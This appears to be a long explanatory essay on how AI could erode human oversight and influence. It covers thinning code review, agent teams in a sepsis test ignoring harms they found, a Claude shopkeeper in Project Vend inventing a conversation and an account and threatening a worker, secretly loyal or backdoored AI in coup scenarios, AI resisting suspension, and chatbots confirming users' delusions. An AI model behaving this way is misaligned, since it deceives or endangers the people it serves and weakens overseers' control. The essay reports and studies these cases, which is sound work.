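Managers also rely on human review to control the AI agents that work for them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how that review became less thorough at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that became part of the product.

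He et al. studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its target in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company closed the gap mostly by having AI review the code.

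| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of changes also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. People commented on more changes in total than before because there were more reviewers, but the typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. The number of changes the typical reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled.

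Code quality did not visibly decline. Developers can revert a change that causes trouble, and the share of reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and the company may have lost little by dropping reviews that rarely found anything. But developers only revert a change once somebody has noticed a problem. He and colleagues warn that the measure misses defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, and that a rapid increase in new code can dilute the share of reverts.

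Managers at this company gave up some supervision because the target measured how many changes were finished, not how carefully anyone had read them. No agent tried to escape supervision. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the managers could still set goals and intervene, but they had become less able to sense what was happening, which control also requires. They could recover that ability by slowing down or hiring reviewers. This will become harder if fewer people know the code well enough to judge it, or if rivals who don't slow down win the customers.

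The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had generous AI budgets and a lot of new code. Companies with fewer resources might find it harder to replace human review with anything reliable.

### Why a team of agents can be less careful than one

If AI agents check each other's work, human managers might not need to check it themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as well as a single agent based on the same model. Each team had one agent as project manager and eight as programmers.

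In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. But 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and the budget was enough to treat only 14. Software that kept to the budget would therefore send home at least half of the patients with sepsis, so the agents had to choose between meeting the budget and saving lives.

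Teams were more willing than single agents to let patients die. The team's software caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did find one, they more often ignored it, excused it or left it to another agent. Across all the models, the single agents' advantage averaged 24 points, but it fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it.

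This behaviour comes partly from good training. Developers want an agent to do its assigned task and leave the rest alone, and the break-ins of 2026 show why. But if eight agents each write one part of a program and none is responsible for the whole, the program can fail its patients even when every agent follows its instructions.

Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The safety lead restored testing and repair, while the written requirements seem to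 have made the agents generally more cautious.

The evidence from other tasks is more mixed. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well, and the combined remedy only partly closed it for Opus 4.6. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical scores of teams using an older model above those of a single agent. The researchers tested only Claude models and deliberately gave the software teams incompatible goals, so the results don't show how often ordinary teams behave like this.

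The results show that a company that has approved a single agent can't assume a team of such agents will be equally careful. They also raise doubts about replacing human reviewers with AI ones, although the software company's reviewers had a different job. Those reviewers checked individual changes for defects, whereas the sepsis teams failed because nobody took charge of the whole task.

### An AI in charge of a shop

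In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had an AI, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and asked Andon Labs' staff to fill the shelves. It lost money because it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. It also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

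The model also managed people badly. It invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The threat was harmless in an experiment, but a contractor who depended on the shop for a living could have lost work because of the invented conversation.

Anthropic reported better results from newer models in a second phase later that year. It found that making the shopkeeper follow set procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, helped more than adding another AI as chief executive. Models have improved much since then, so these mistakes are weak evidence of what an AI manager would do today. Still, Srinivasan and colleagues also found that explicit rules worked better than adding more agents to check on the first.

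### Whose goal does the harm?

A courier whose score drops because she was sick can't tell from the score whether her managers intended that. As with the scheduler that exhausted its courier, the harm is misuse if the managers wanted to discourage all absence, and misalignment if they forgot about illness. She may only need to report the mistake if they forgot, but she would need a union, a court or a new law to make them change a penalty they intended.

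What an employer does after learning of the harm is the best evidence of whether it was an oversight or a choice. An employer who keeps the rule has chosen to accept its effects, even if they began as an oversight. The same applies to the fraud detector. Dismissing an honest driver costs a company very little if another driver can take the next ride, though the dismissed driver may lose a livelihood. A company that knows this and still won't pay for proper review has chosen to let drivers bear the losses from its mistakes. Some employers would like to be more generous but fear that rivals would undercut them. The risk is then structural, and a law that binds all of them can help even when appeals to individual employers fail.

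The sepsis software is harder to classify. Its customer asked for both safety and low cost, and a single agent with the same model usually gave more weight to the patients than the team did, so the worse choice came from how the work was divided. Replacing one member of the team would change little, as with the thousands of agents that bid down couriers' wages. But those agents belonged to competing firms that no one could reorganise, whereas a single manager could appoint a safety lead for the sepsis team in an afternoon.

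The two losses of control can also occur together. A company might let a team of agents run its warehouse, including the rota and dismissals, and employ one person to approve their decisions. A worker who appealed against dismissal would reach a human, as the directive requires of platforms, but that person might know no more than the worker about why the agents had selected them for dismissal.

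## How could people lose rights they now hold?

Few people can look for another government the way a worker unfairly dismissed by software can look for another employer. When the state wrongs them, they depend on rights, which are claims that somebody can make the state honour. A government can repeal a right, or leave it in law while nobody has the power to enforce it. Governments have already used software to take money unlawfully from hundreds of thousands of people. AI may also free rulers from needing soldiers and officials who might disobey, and states may care less about citizens whose work they no longer need, but these are still only forecasts.

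### Robodebt

Australia adjusts several welfare benefits to what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, its government tried to recover overpayments through an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt. The judge Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the software took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the period the report covered, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight.

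Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income the software assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
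| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | None claimed | A$100 |

She declared everything correctly and owes nothing. The software calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights she didn't work, a total of A$5,200. The department adds a 10% "recovery fee", which brings her debt to A$5,720. Averaging is accurate for people on a steady wage, but students and casual workers often earn different amounts each fortnight.

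The department asked people to explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, or their explanation did not satisfy the department, it assumed they owed the money. It took repayments out of their benefits, seized tax refunds and sent debt collectors. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the employer for details. Under the new scheme, the person accused had to do that work.

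In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court said the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The court also referred to many documented deaths connected with a Robodebt, and the settlement covers people who became mentally ill after such a death.

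The department's lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. According to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, the proposal that went to Cabinet avoided this problem by not mentioning averaging, and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

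People could appeal to a tribunal, and many who did won. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. But it heard these cases in private and did not publish the decisions, so a ruling helped only the person who had appealed. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Professor Carney, held that the method itself was unlawful. The department found no grounds to challenge the decision, did not mention it in later cases, and went on averaging. It could have sought a second, public hearing in any of the cases it lost. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against this because it would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

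The government has since refunded or cancelled the debts. It paid A$112 million under a first settlement. After the royal commission uncovered thousands of documents, it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each before deductions. Claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring them much more. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia says it does not expect the individually assessed payments to start until mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

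Australia has also replaced the tribunal. The new one must publish decisions with significant conclusions of law, can compel a department to attend a hearing, and must tell ministers about errors that recur across cases. Kyrou believes that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on averaging by March 2017. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that the government consider opening its algorithms to independent experts and giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. An audit would matter most for people who never appeal, as was the case for nearly all of Robodebt's victims.

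### The Dutch childcare scandal

Publishing the rulings would not have saved parents in the Netherlands, because the courts there upheld the rule that ruined them. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance, and in the early years it checked claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. If it found a mistake, such as a parent not having paid their full contribution, it could set the allowance at zero and reclaim everything.

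A family that had received €12,000 and fallen €200 short on its own contribution could therefore have to repay the full €12,000. If officials suspected gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal monthly instalments, in this case €500 each. Parents who could not pay risked losing their cars and homes.

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, traces the rigidity to a deliberate choice. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet rejected it, arguing in effect that the benefits office had so many payments to make that it should "operate like a machine".

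In 2013 the Dutch benefits office began using a risk model that learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications and picked out suspicious ones for officials to check. The Dutch data protection authority found the model discriminatory because it used applicants' nationality as an indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The office also had a financial reason to find mistakes, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly. The amount recovered was a proxy goal that did not take into account whether the parents had done anything wrong.

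Parents could take their cases to the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, but it accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A second parliamentary inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed, and that the patterns behind the scandal persisted.

More than 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government had assessed all their applications by the end of 2025, according to a letter in the official gazette (Officiële Bekendmakingen). Recognised victims receive at least €30,000. Government figures published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) put the average payment at €40,400 and the total at just over €1.7 billion, which implies about 42,000 recognised parents.

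A sceptic can fairly question whether these cases have much to do with AI. Robodebt used simple division, the Dutch model only sorted applications, and neither system had aims of its own. Governments wanted to save money and catch cheats, and clerks with calculators could have applied both rules. Dutch officials did apply the harshest rule themselves, so human involvement does not guarantee leniency.

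Automation still changed what the Australian government could do. A compliance officer can review a limited number of files and may notice that a debt makes no sense, whereas software can send hundreds of thousands of demands for little more than the cost of sending one. More capable AI would allow a government to automate decisions that now require judgement, such as whether a parent is fit to keep a child. AI could also give every claimant a good advocate, or detect that 431 rulings had reached similar conclusions. But the Australian government already had legal advice against its scheme, and may not have wanted more evidence of the problem.

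### Orders that nobody can refuse

Rulers usually need many people to help them commit serious abuses. Soldiers have to point guns at crowds, officials have to sign orders and informants have to report their neighbours, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup planned to storm the Russian parliament, but special forces officers refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days.

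The more people an order needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. If it needs n people and each refuses with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2%, the chance that everyone obeys is about 2% for 200 people and 82% for ten. Real soldiers watch each other, so refusals spread or fail to start, and a single refusal rarely stops an army. But a ruler who replaces 190 of the 200 people with machines has far fewer people to persuade.

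Informants are easier for AI to replace than soldiers. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants for a population of 16 million. If 16 million people each wrote 100 messages a day, at 50 tokens (word fragments) per message, a language model would have to read 80 billion tokens a day. At ten cents per million tokens, which companies already charged for small models in 2025, this would cost $8,000 a day. The state would no longer need a quarter of a million people to listen, though it would still need access to the messages and people to make the arrests.

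Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways to do it:

- **Open loyalty:** A head of state or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that answer only to him, so he no longer needs human supporters.
- **Secret loyalty:** Somebody at an AI company trains a system to serve them while it appears to serve its buyers. Military robots could pass every security test and turn on the government after the army had deployed them.
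- **Exclusive access:** A few officials or executives have the only AI that far exceeds human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

No one has staged a coup that relied on AI systems, so the evidence concerns the conditions that would make one possible, such as AI obedience. The models that Lynch and colleagues tested with a dishonest founder differed widely in how readily they obeyed him. AI systems therefore need not be more obedient than soldiers, but their developers largely determine how obedient they are. A developer can quickly give every copy of a model the same new disposition, which a general cannot do with an army.

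The best reason for doubt is that no army can yet fight without people. Replacing them would take years, during which the plotters would still depend on soldiers, engineers and legislators, who could object. Rival agencies would also have AI. How much this protects people depends on whether anyone recognises the danger in time. They might miss it, because each purchase of an autonomous system may look like a sensible way to save lives or keep up with a foreign army.

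Plotters would also depend on their AI systems to obey them. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks that anyone who attempted such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters could not easily use people to control those systems.

*AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and audit models for secret loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that several institutions have access to the most capable models. These measures would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. They also require an AI that sometimes disobeys its operator, as Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would.

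### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed over who may set limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) describes the litigation in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic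 asked the full court in October to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

There is a democratic argument for the government's position. Voters can remove a president and courts can restrain one, but the public does not elect the directors of an AI company. A supplier that can make a model refuse an unlawful order could also make it refuse a lawful one during a war. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear would come from this kind of influence.

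The argument for Anthropic's limits is that existing law relies on surveillance being laborious. A rule that lets an agency collect scattered records does little harm when nobody has time to read them, but a great deal once a model can combine them into a file on every citizen. Autonomous weapons likewise remove a practical check, since they replace soldiers who might refuse orders. If the law does not yet address these changes, a supplier's contract may be the only limit.

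However, a contract is a poor substitute for legislation, because the Pentagon can change suppliers and a company can change its policy. A statute that banned both uses would bind every supplier and administration until a legislature repealed it, and no one would have to trust Anthropic.

### Do states respect people because they need them?

Even a government that needs no soldiers may need its citizens to pay taxes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that states respond to their citizens because they depend on those citizens' work. If AI did most of the work, governments would depend on taxes from AI companies instead and lose much of their reason to look after people. Irwin and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which earn most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from their citizens' labour.

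Saudi Arabia is an example of a state that is independent of its people. It is a high-income country that spends heavily on its citizens, so the claim that most people in such states live in abject poverty is wrong in its case. Saudis have public services and subsidies but no vote for a national legislature with the power to make laws. If AI made other states similarly independent of their people, citizens might lose their say in government even if they remained comfortable.

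Researchers disagree about whether oil causes this. The political scientist Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries and found that those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Many oil states, however, were autocracies before drilling began. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as they came to rely on resources.

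Norway was already a democracy when companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969, and has remained one. It saves much of the income in a public fund worth about two trillion dollars, or more than $350,000 per inhabitant. This is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but weaker evidence about AI, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay substantial taxes, and their government has always needed them to.

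People can be economically necessary and still have few rights. The Gulf states depend on millions of foreign workers, who have fewer rights than citizens even though the economy could more easily do without the citizens' work. Ancient Greece depended on slaves. Being needed protects workers when they can strike, which is why rulers who fear strikes ban unions.

Children, pensioners and many disabled people do no paid work, yet democracies give them rights and spend a large share of their budgets on them. A defender of the leverage theory can answer that these groups get their influence from workers, who have children, expect to grow old and may become disabled, and that they would lose it in an economy without workers. But some of the reasons these groups are protected don't depend on anyone's wages. Pensioners vote, and many people protect children who are not their own because they think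 it right.

The victims of Robodebt had little economic leverage, since many lived on benefits. They won through lawyers, journalists and a public inquiry rather than a strike. But they waited years, and the government had chosen them as a source of savings. This suggests that leverage matters more for discouraging a government from attacking a right than for enforcing one that courts already recognise. Courts also protect people only while those in power obey judgments, and a ruler with an obedient automated army would have less reason to obey them.

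Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the tokens that AI systems process, charged when a customer buys the service, and want governments to adopt it while they still have an incentive to do so. The tax could pay for pensions and schools, but it would not restore workers' bargaining power, and it could make governments more dependent on AI companies. Its one advantage for citizens is that it falls on final consumption, so the state would keep some interest in people having money to spend.

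### Rights for AI systems

Some scholars propose giving future AI systems rights, either because the systems might have moral status or because people could then make bargains with them. Opponents worry that a right to exist would stop people from shutting down a dangerous machine. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark among those who share this worry.

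Alexander and Simon argue that American law could protect an AI system's existence and still let people shut it down. They distinguish a kill switch, which destroys a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and stores its weights and current state so that somebody can restart it. Courts already permit reversible restrictions on human liberty to protect public safety, such as quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial. A right to continued existence would therefore make permanent deletion hard to justify but still allow mandatory suspension, with regular reviews of whether the system was still dangerous.

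The problem arises only for systems that the law treats as natural persons, as it does human beings. A corporation is also a legal person, but the state creates it and can dissolve it. Alexander and Simon would consider natural personhood only for systems that met criteria such as sentience and the capacity for self-government. They don't think current language models qualify, and they neither recommend nor oppose building systems that would.

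They also suggest that rights could make shutdown easier, because an AI that expects suspension and a fair review has less reason to resist than one that expects deletion. This would reduce only some of the resistance that instrumental convergence predicts. An AI that wants to cure a disease might accept a month's pause, but one that wants to control a market would lose its chance if rivals took over while it was suspended, so a promise to restart it would be worth little. Such a system may resist suspension almost as strongly as deletion, with or without rights.

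Giving AI systems rights could cause conflicts beyond shutdown. Human rights are based on the assumption that people cannot copy themselves. If a country with ten million voters gave the vote to AI persons, a company that ran twenty million copies of one model could win every election. A right to privacy might prevent inspectors from reading a model's reasoning, which is one way they look for secret loyalties. A developer might also invoke its model's rights to stop regulators from interfering in its own business.

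Some rights for AI may still be acceptable. Children and foreign residents have rights without having the vote, and a law against tormenting a sentient machine would restrict only people who wanted to torment it. The danger to people comes mainly from giving AI rights that confer power, such as the right to vote, own unlimited property or refuse inspection.

### Which losses require misalignment

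Neither benefit scandal required a misaligned AI. Robodebt did what the government had asked, and more reliable software would have calculated the same false debts. It was misuse to the extent that officials knew the debts were unlawful or did not care whether they were. On the broad reading it was also unfriendly, because anyone who had read the legal advice could have expected it to harm people.

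An army of machines openly loyal to its commander would be well aligned with that commander, and better alignment would make the commander more secure. A secretly loyal system is harder to classify, because it obeys the person who corrupted it but is misaligned with the government that bought it. Testing for misalignment could expose the secret loyalty but would not detect a problem with the open one.

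The loss of economic leverage is a structural risk because it could result from millions of ordinary decisions to buy the cheaper service, without any machine disobeying or anyone plotting. Of the dangers to rights, only a conflict with AI systems that hold rights themselves depends on machines having aims of their own, and even then a human legislature would first have to grant them the power.

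## Could these losses add up to a permanent loss of human influence?

People who lose one kind of influence can often use another to win it back. Workers who lose a legal protection can strike, and people whom no employer needs can vote for a government that taxes the machines' owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken all these kinds of influence at once, until people could not recover any of them. This could happen without a machine seizing power or anyone planning it. The argument gives good reason to think that most people could lose influence this way, but it is less convincing as a prediction that humanity as a whole would lose control permanently.

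### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues offer two reasons why economies, cultures and governments broadly give people what they want, though with terrible exceptions. People steer these institutions on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they would fail if they neglected people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

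A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and can pay for it because somebody else needs the customer's work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%. If machines did the work, most customers would lose the income that lets them influence what businesses produce.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives citizens leverage. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the cruellest systems of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state that relied on machines instead could neglect those needs without collapsing as a result.

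The argument about culture is similar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that destroyed their communities tended to disappear too. If AI systems write, select and spread much of what people read, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. An early and nearly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Even models from other companies would then imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.

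Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and reach more people through digital media, yet have little influence within modern states. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

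### One loop, step by step

Suppose a country charges companies a levy for each worker they replace with a machine, and uses the money for retraining. A warehouse company automates half its sites anyway and saves a great deal on wages. It spends part of the savings on a campaign to abolish the levy, using AI systems to draft its submissions and identify legislators who might change their votes. Meanwhile, the warehouse workers' union has lost half its members and the dues that funded its own campaigns.

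The legislature abolishes the levy. Automating the remaining warehouses is now cheaper, so the company does it, and its rivals have to follow. When the next labour law comes up for debate, the companies have more money and the union has fewer members. The treasury also collects a larger share of its revenue from automated companies, so ministers have a stronger reason to listen to them.

Culture can strengthen the same loop. The company might pay for advertising that presents the levy as a tax on progress. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes. Links between business, politics and culture can protect people, as when a government regulates a market, but they can also spread damage from one to another.

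Trying to repair one institution can also put more strain on another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. For example, taxing the machines to pay everyone an income would make people dependent on the government. Similarly, laws against manipulative AI-generated media give the state more power over what people read.

A loop like this can level off before all influence is lost. Suppose workers lose 10% of their original influence in the first round, and each later loss is g times the one before. If g is less than 1, the losses add up to 10% / (1 − g). That is 20% when g is 0.5, but 100% when g is 0.9. Kulveit and colleagues describe the feedback without estimating how strong it is, and most of the disagreement about their conclusion is over that strength.

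### Why no AI has to seek power, and why the loss might last

Every AI system in the warehouse example does what its operator asks. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from human interests even while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Competition drives this drift, whereas the takeover argument relies on AI systems seeking power. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision are slower and more expensive than competitors that don't, and governments fear falling behind other governments. Evidence that AI systems have no goals of their own therefore doesn't refute the argument that competition could erode human influence.

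Several things could make the loss hard to reverse. People stop learning skills they expect machines to have, and firms stop teaching those skills, so after a generation few people could take the work back. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret may become too complex for citizens to understand without AI help. A government with automated surveillance could break up a protest movement before it grew. A country that restored human control on its own might fall behind other countries in trade or military strength.

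People might also not notice the loss, because the economy could be growing quickly at the time. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible and plausibly end in extinction, and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Each of these obstacles would make recovery harder, but none makes it impossible by itself. The loss would be permanent only if most of them held in every powerful country at the same time.

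### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about a smaller kind of disempowerment, between one person and a chatbot. The study analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

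Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, press them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they feel the opposite, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who relies on GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

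A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded that potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human rater's.

| What might happen to the user | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it did happen |
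|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements that are not the user's own | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions against the user's values | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column also draws on moderate cases, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the severe rate. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Even at the severe rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for false beliefs.

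The risk varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the rise continued over several months. The users who gave ratings may also have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within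 those topics.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often including regret, but above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief. Someone who still believes a falsehood doesn't know there is anything to resent, unlike someone who regrets a message they sent. A developer who trained a chatbot on such ratings would be using a proxy goal that leaves out whether the user is thinking clearly. Sharma and colleagues also used 360 artificial prompts to test a scoring model of the kind developers use in training. Selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers.

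The study covers one company's chatbot and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't detect whether a person is gradually handing over more of their life. It also misses harm that nobody reported back to Claude, so its figures for actual harm are probably too low, although the classifier makes mistakes in both directions.

### From private reliance to public influence

The rates in *Who's in Charge?* don't measure how far gradual disempowerment has gone, since a person can rely heavily on a chatbot and still have a job, a vote and union membership. Even a rate of zero would not rule out gradual disempowerment, because people can lose all the leverage that came from their work without ever having used a chatbot.

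Sharma and colleagues suggest one way these losses could add up. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people working with AI will compete with people working alone. If those working with AI are faster, but their work reflects their own values less faithfully, more and more of what a society produces will express values that nobody holds. For instance, a legislator who lets a chatbot write a speech may end up defending a position that neither the legislator nor the voters chose.

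Reliance matters more for a society's ability to notice that something is wrong. Voters can't resist a loss of influence if their assistant's answers keep confirming what they already believe. When millions of people consult the same few models, they may also make the same mistakes, whereas the errors of many separate friends and newspapers partly cancel out. The study gives a reason to watch for this, but it did not examine political beliefs or voting.

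### Would loyal AI systems warn people?

Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated how many people would die in an AI takeover, doubts that gradual disempowerment could end in a complete loss of human influence if developers learned to make AI systems faithfully serve individuals at little extra cost. He raised this objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* and developed it in later exchanges. He argues that people could ask such systems how a new way of running a company or government would affect their own power, and would choose something else if they would lose all of it. Self-interest would be enough, since shareholders who want to stay rich would not vote to impoverish themselves. Greenblatt does worry that some people will use AI to take power from others, but he considers that a different problem.

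Kulveit replied that even very powerful people have less freedom than this assumes. A chief executive who slows a company down to keep people in charge may soon lose the job, so executives often serve the company's growth rather than direct it. Companies and governments develop most AI systems, and they may not want a system that puts its user first. An AI adviser might tell a citizen that the government needs radical reform but refuse to help organise it because its rules forbid political agitation.

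Another participant in the discussion proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI that only satisfies people's preferences won't make them wiser. If somebody prefers not to think about an unpleasant subject, an obedient adviser won't keep raising it. *Who's in Charge?* gives this some support, since users often gave a thumbs-up to conversations in which Claude simply confirmed what they believed.

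Good advice may also fail when a problem requires everyone to act together. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a treaty no human had thought of, or they might compete to make threats they could not take back. He isn't certain which is more likely, and thinks the main open question is whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent.

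Greenblatt and his critics disagree about whether keeping humans in charge would set a company back once or repeatedly. Suppose two companies start out equal, and only one keeps its human owners in charge. If this causes a single loss of 5%, that company stays at 95% of its rival's size. If it falls 5% further behind every year, it is down to about 8% after fifty years. Greenblatt expects a single loss, because a loyal AI could compete as ruthlessly as any other and hand the proceeds to its owners. His critics expect the loss to recur, because people take hours or weeks to make decisions that machines could make in seconds.

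Greenblatt's objection is strongest for people who already have power. Shareholders who get a timely warning can vote, but a courier whose AI adviser correctly predicts that her employer will automate her job still can't prevent it.

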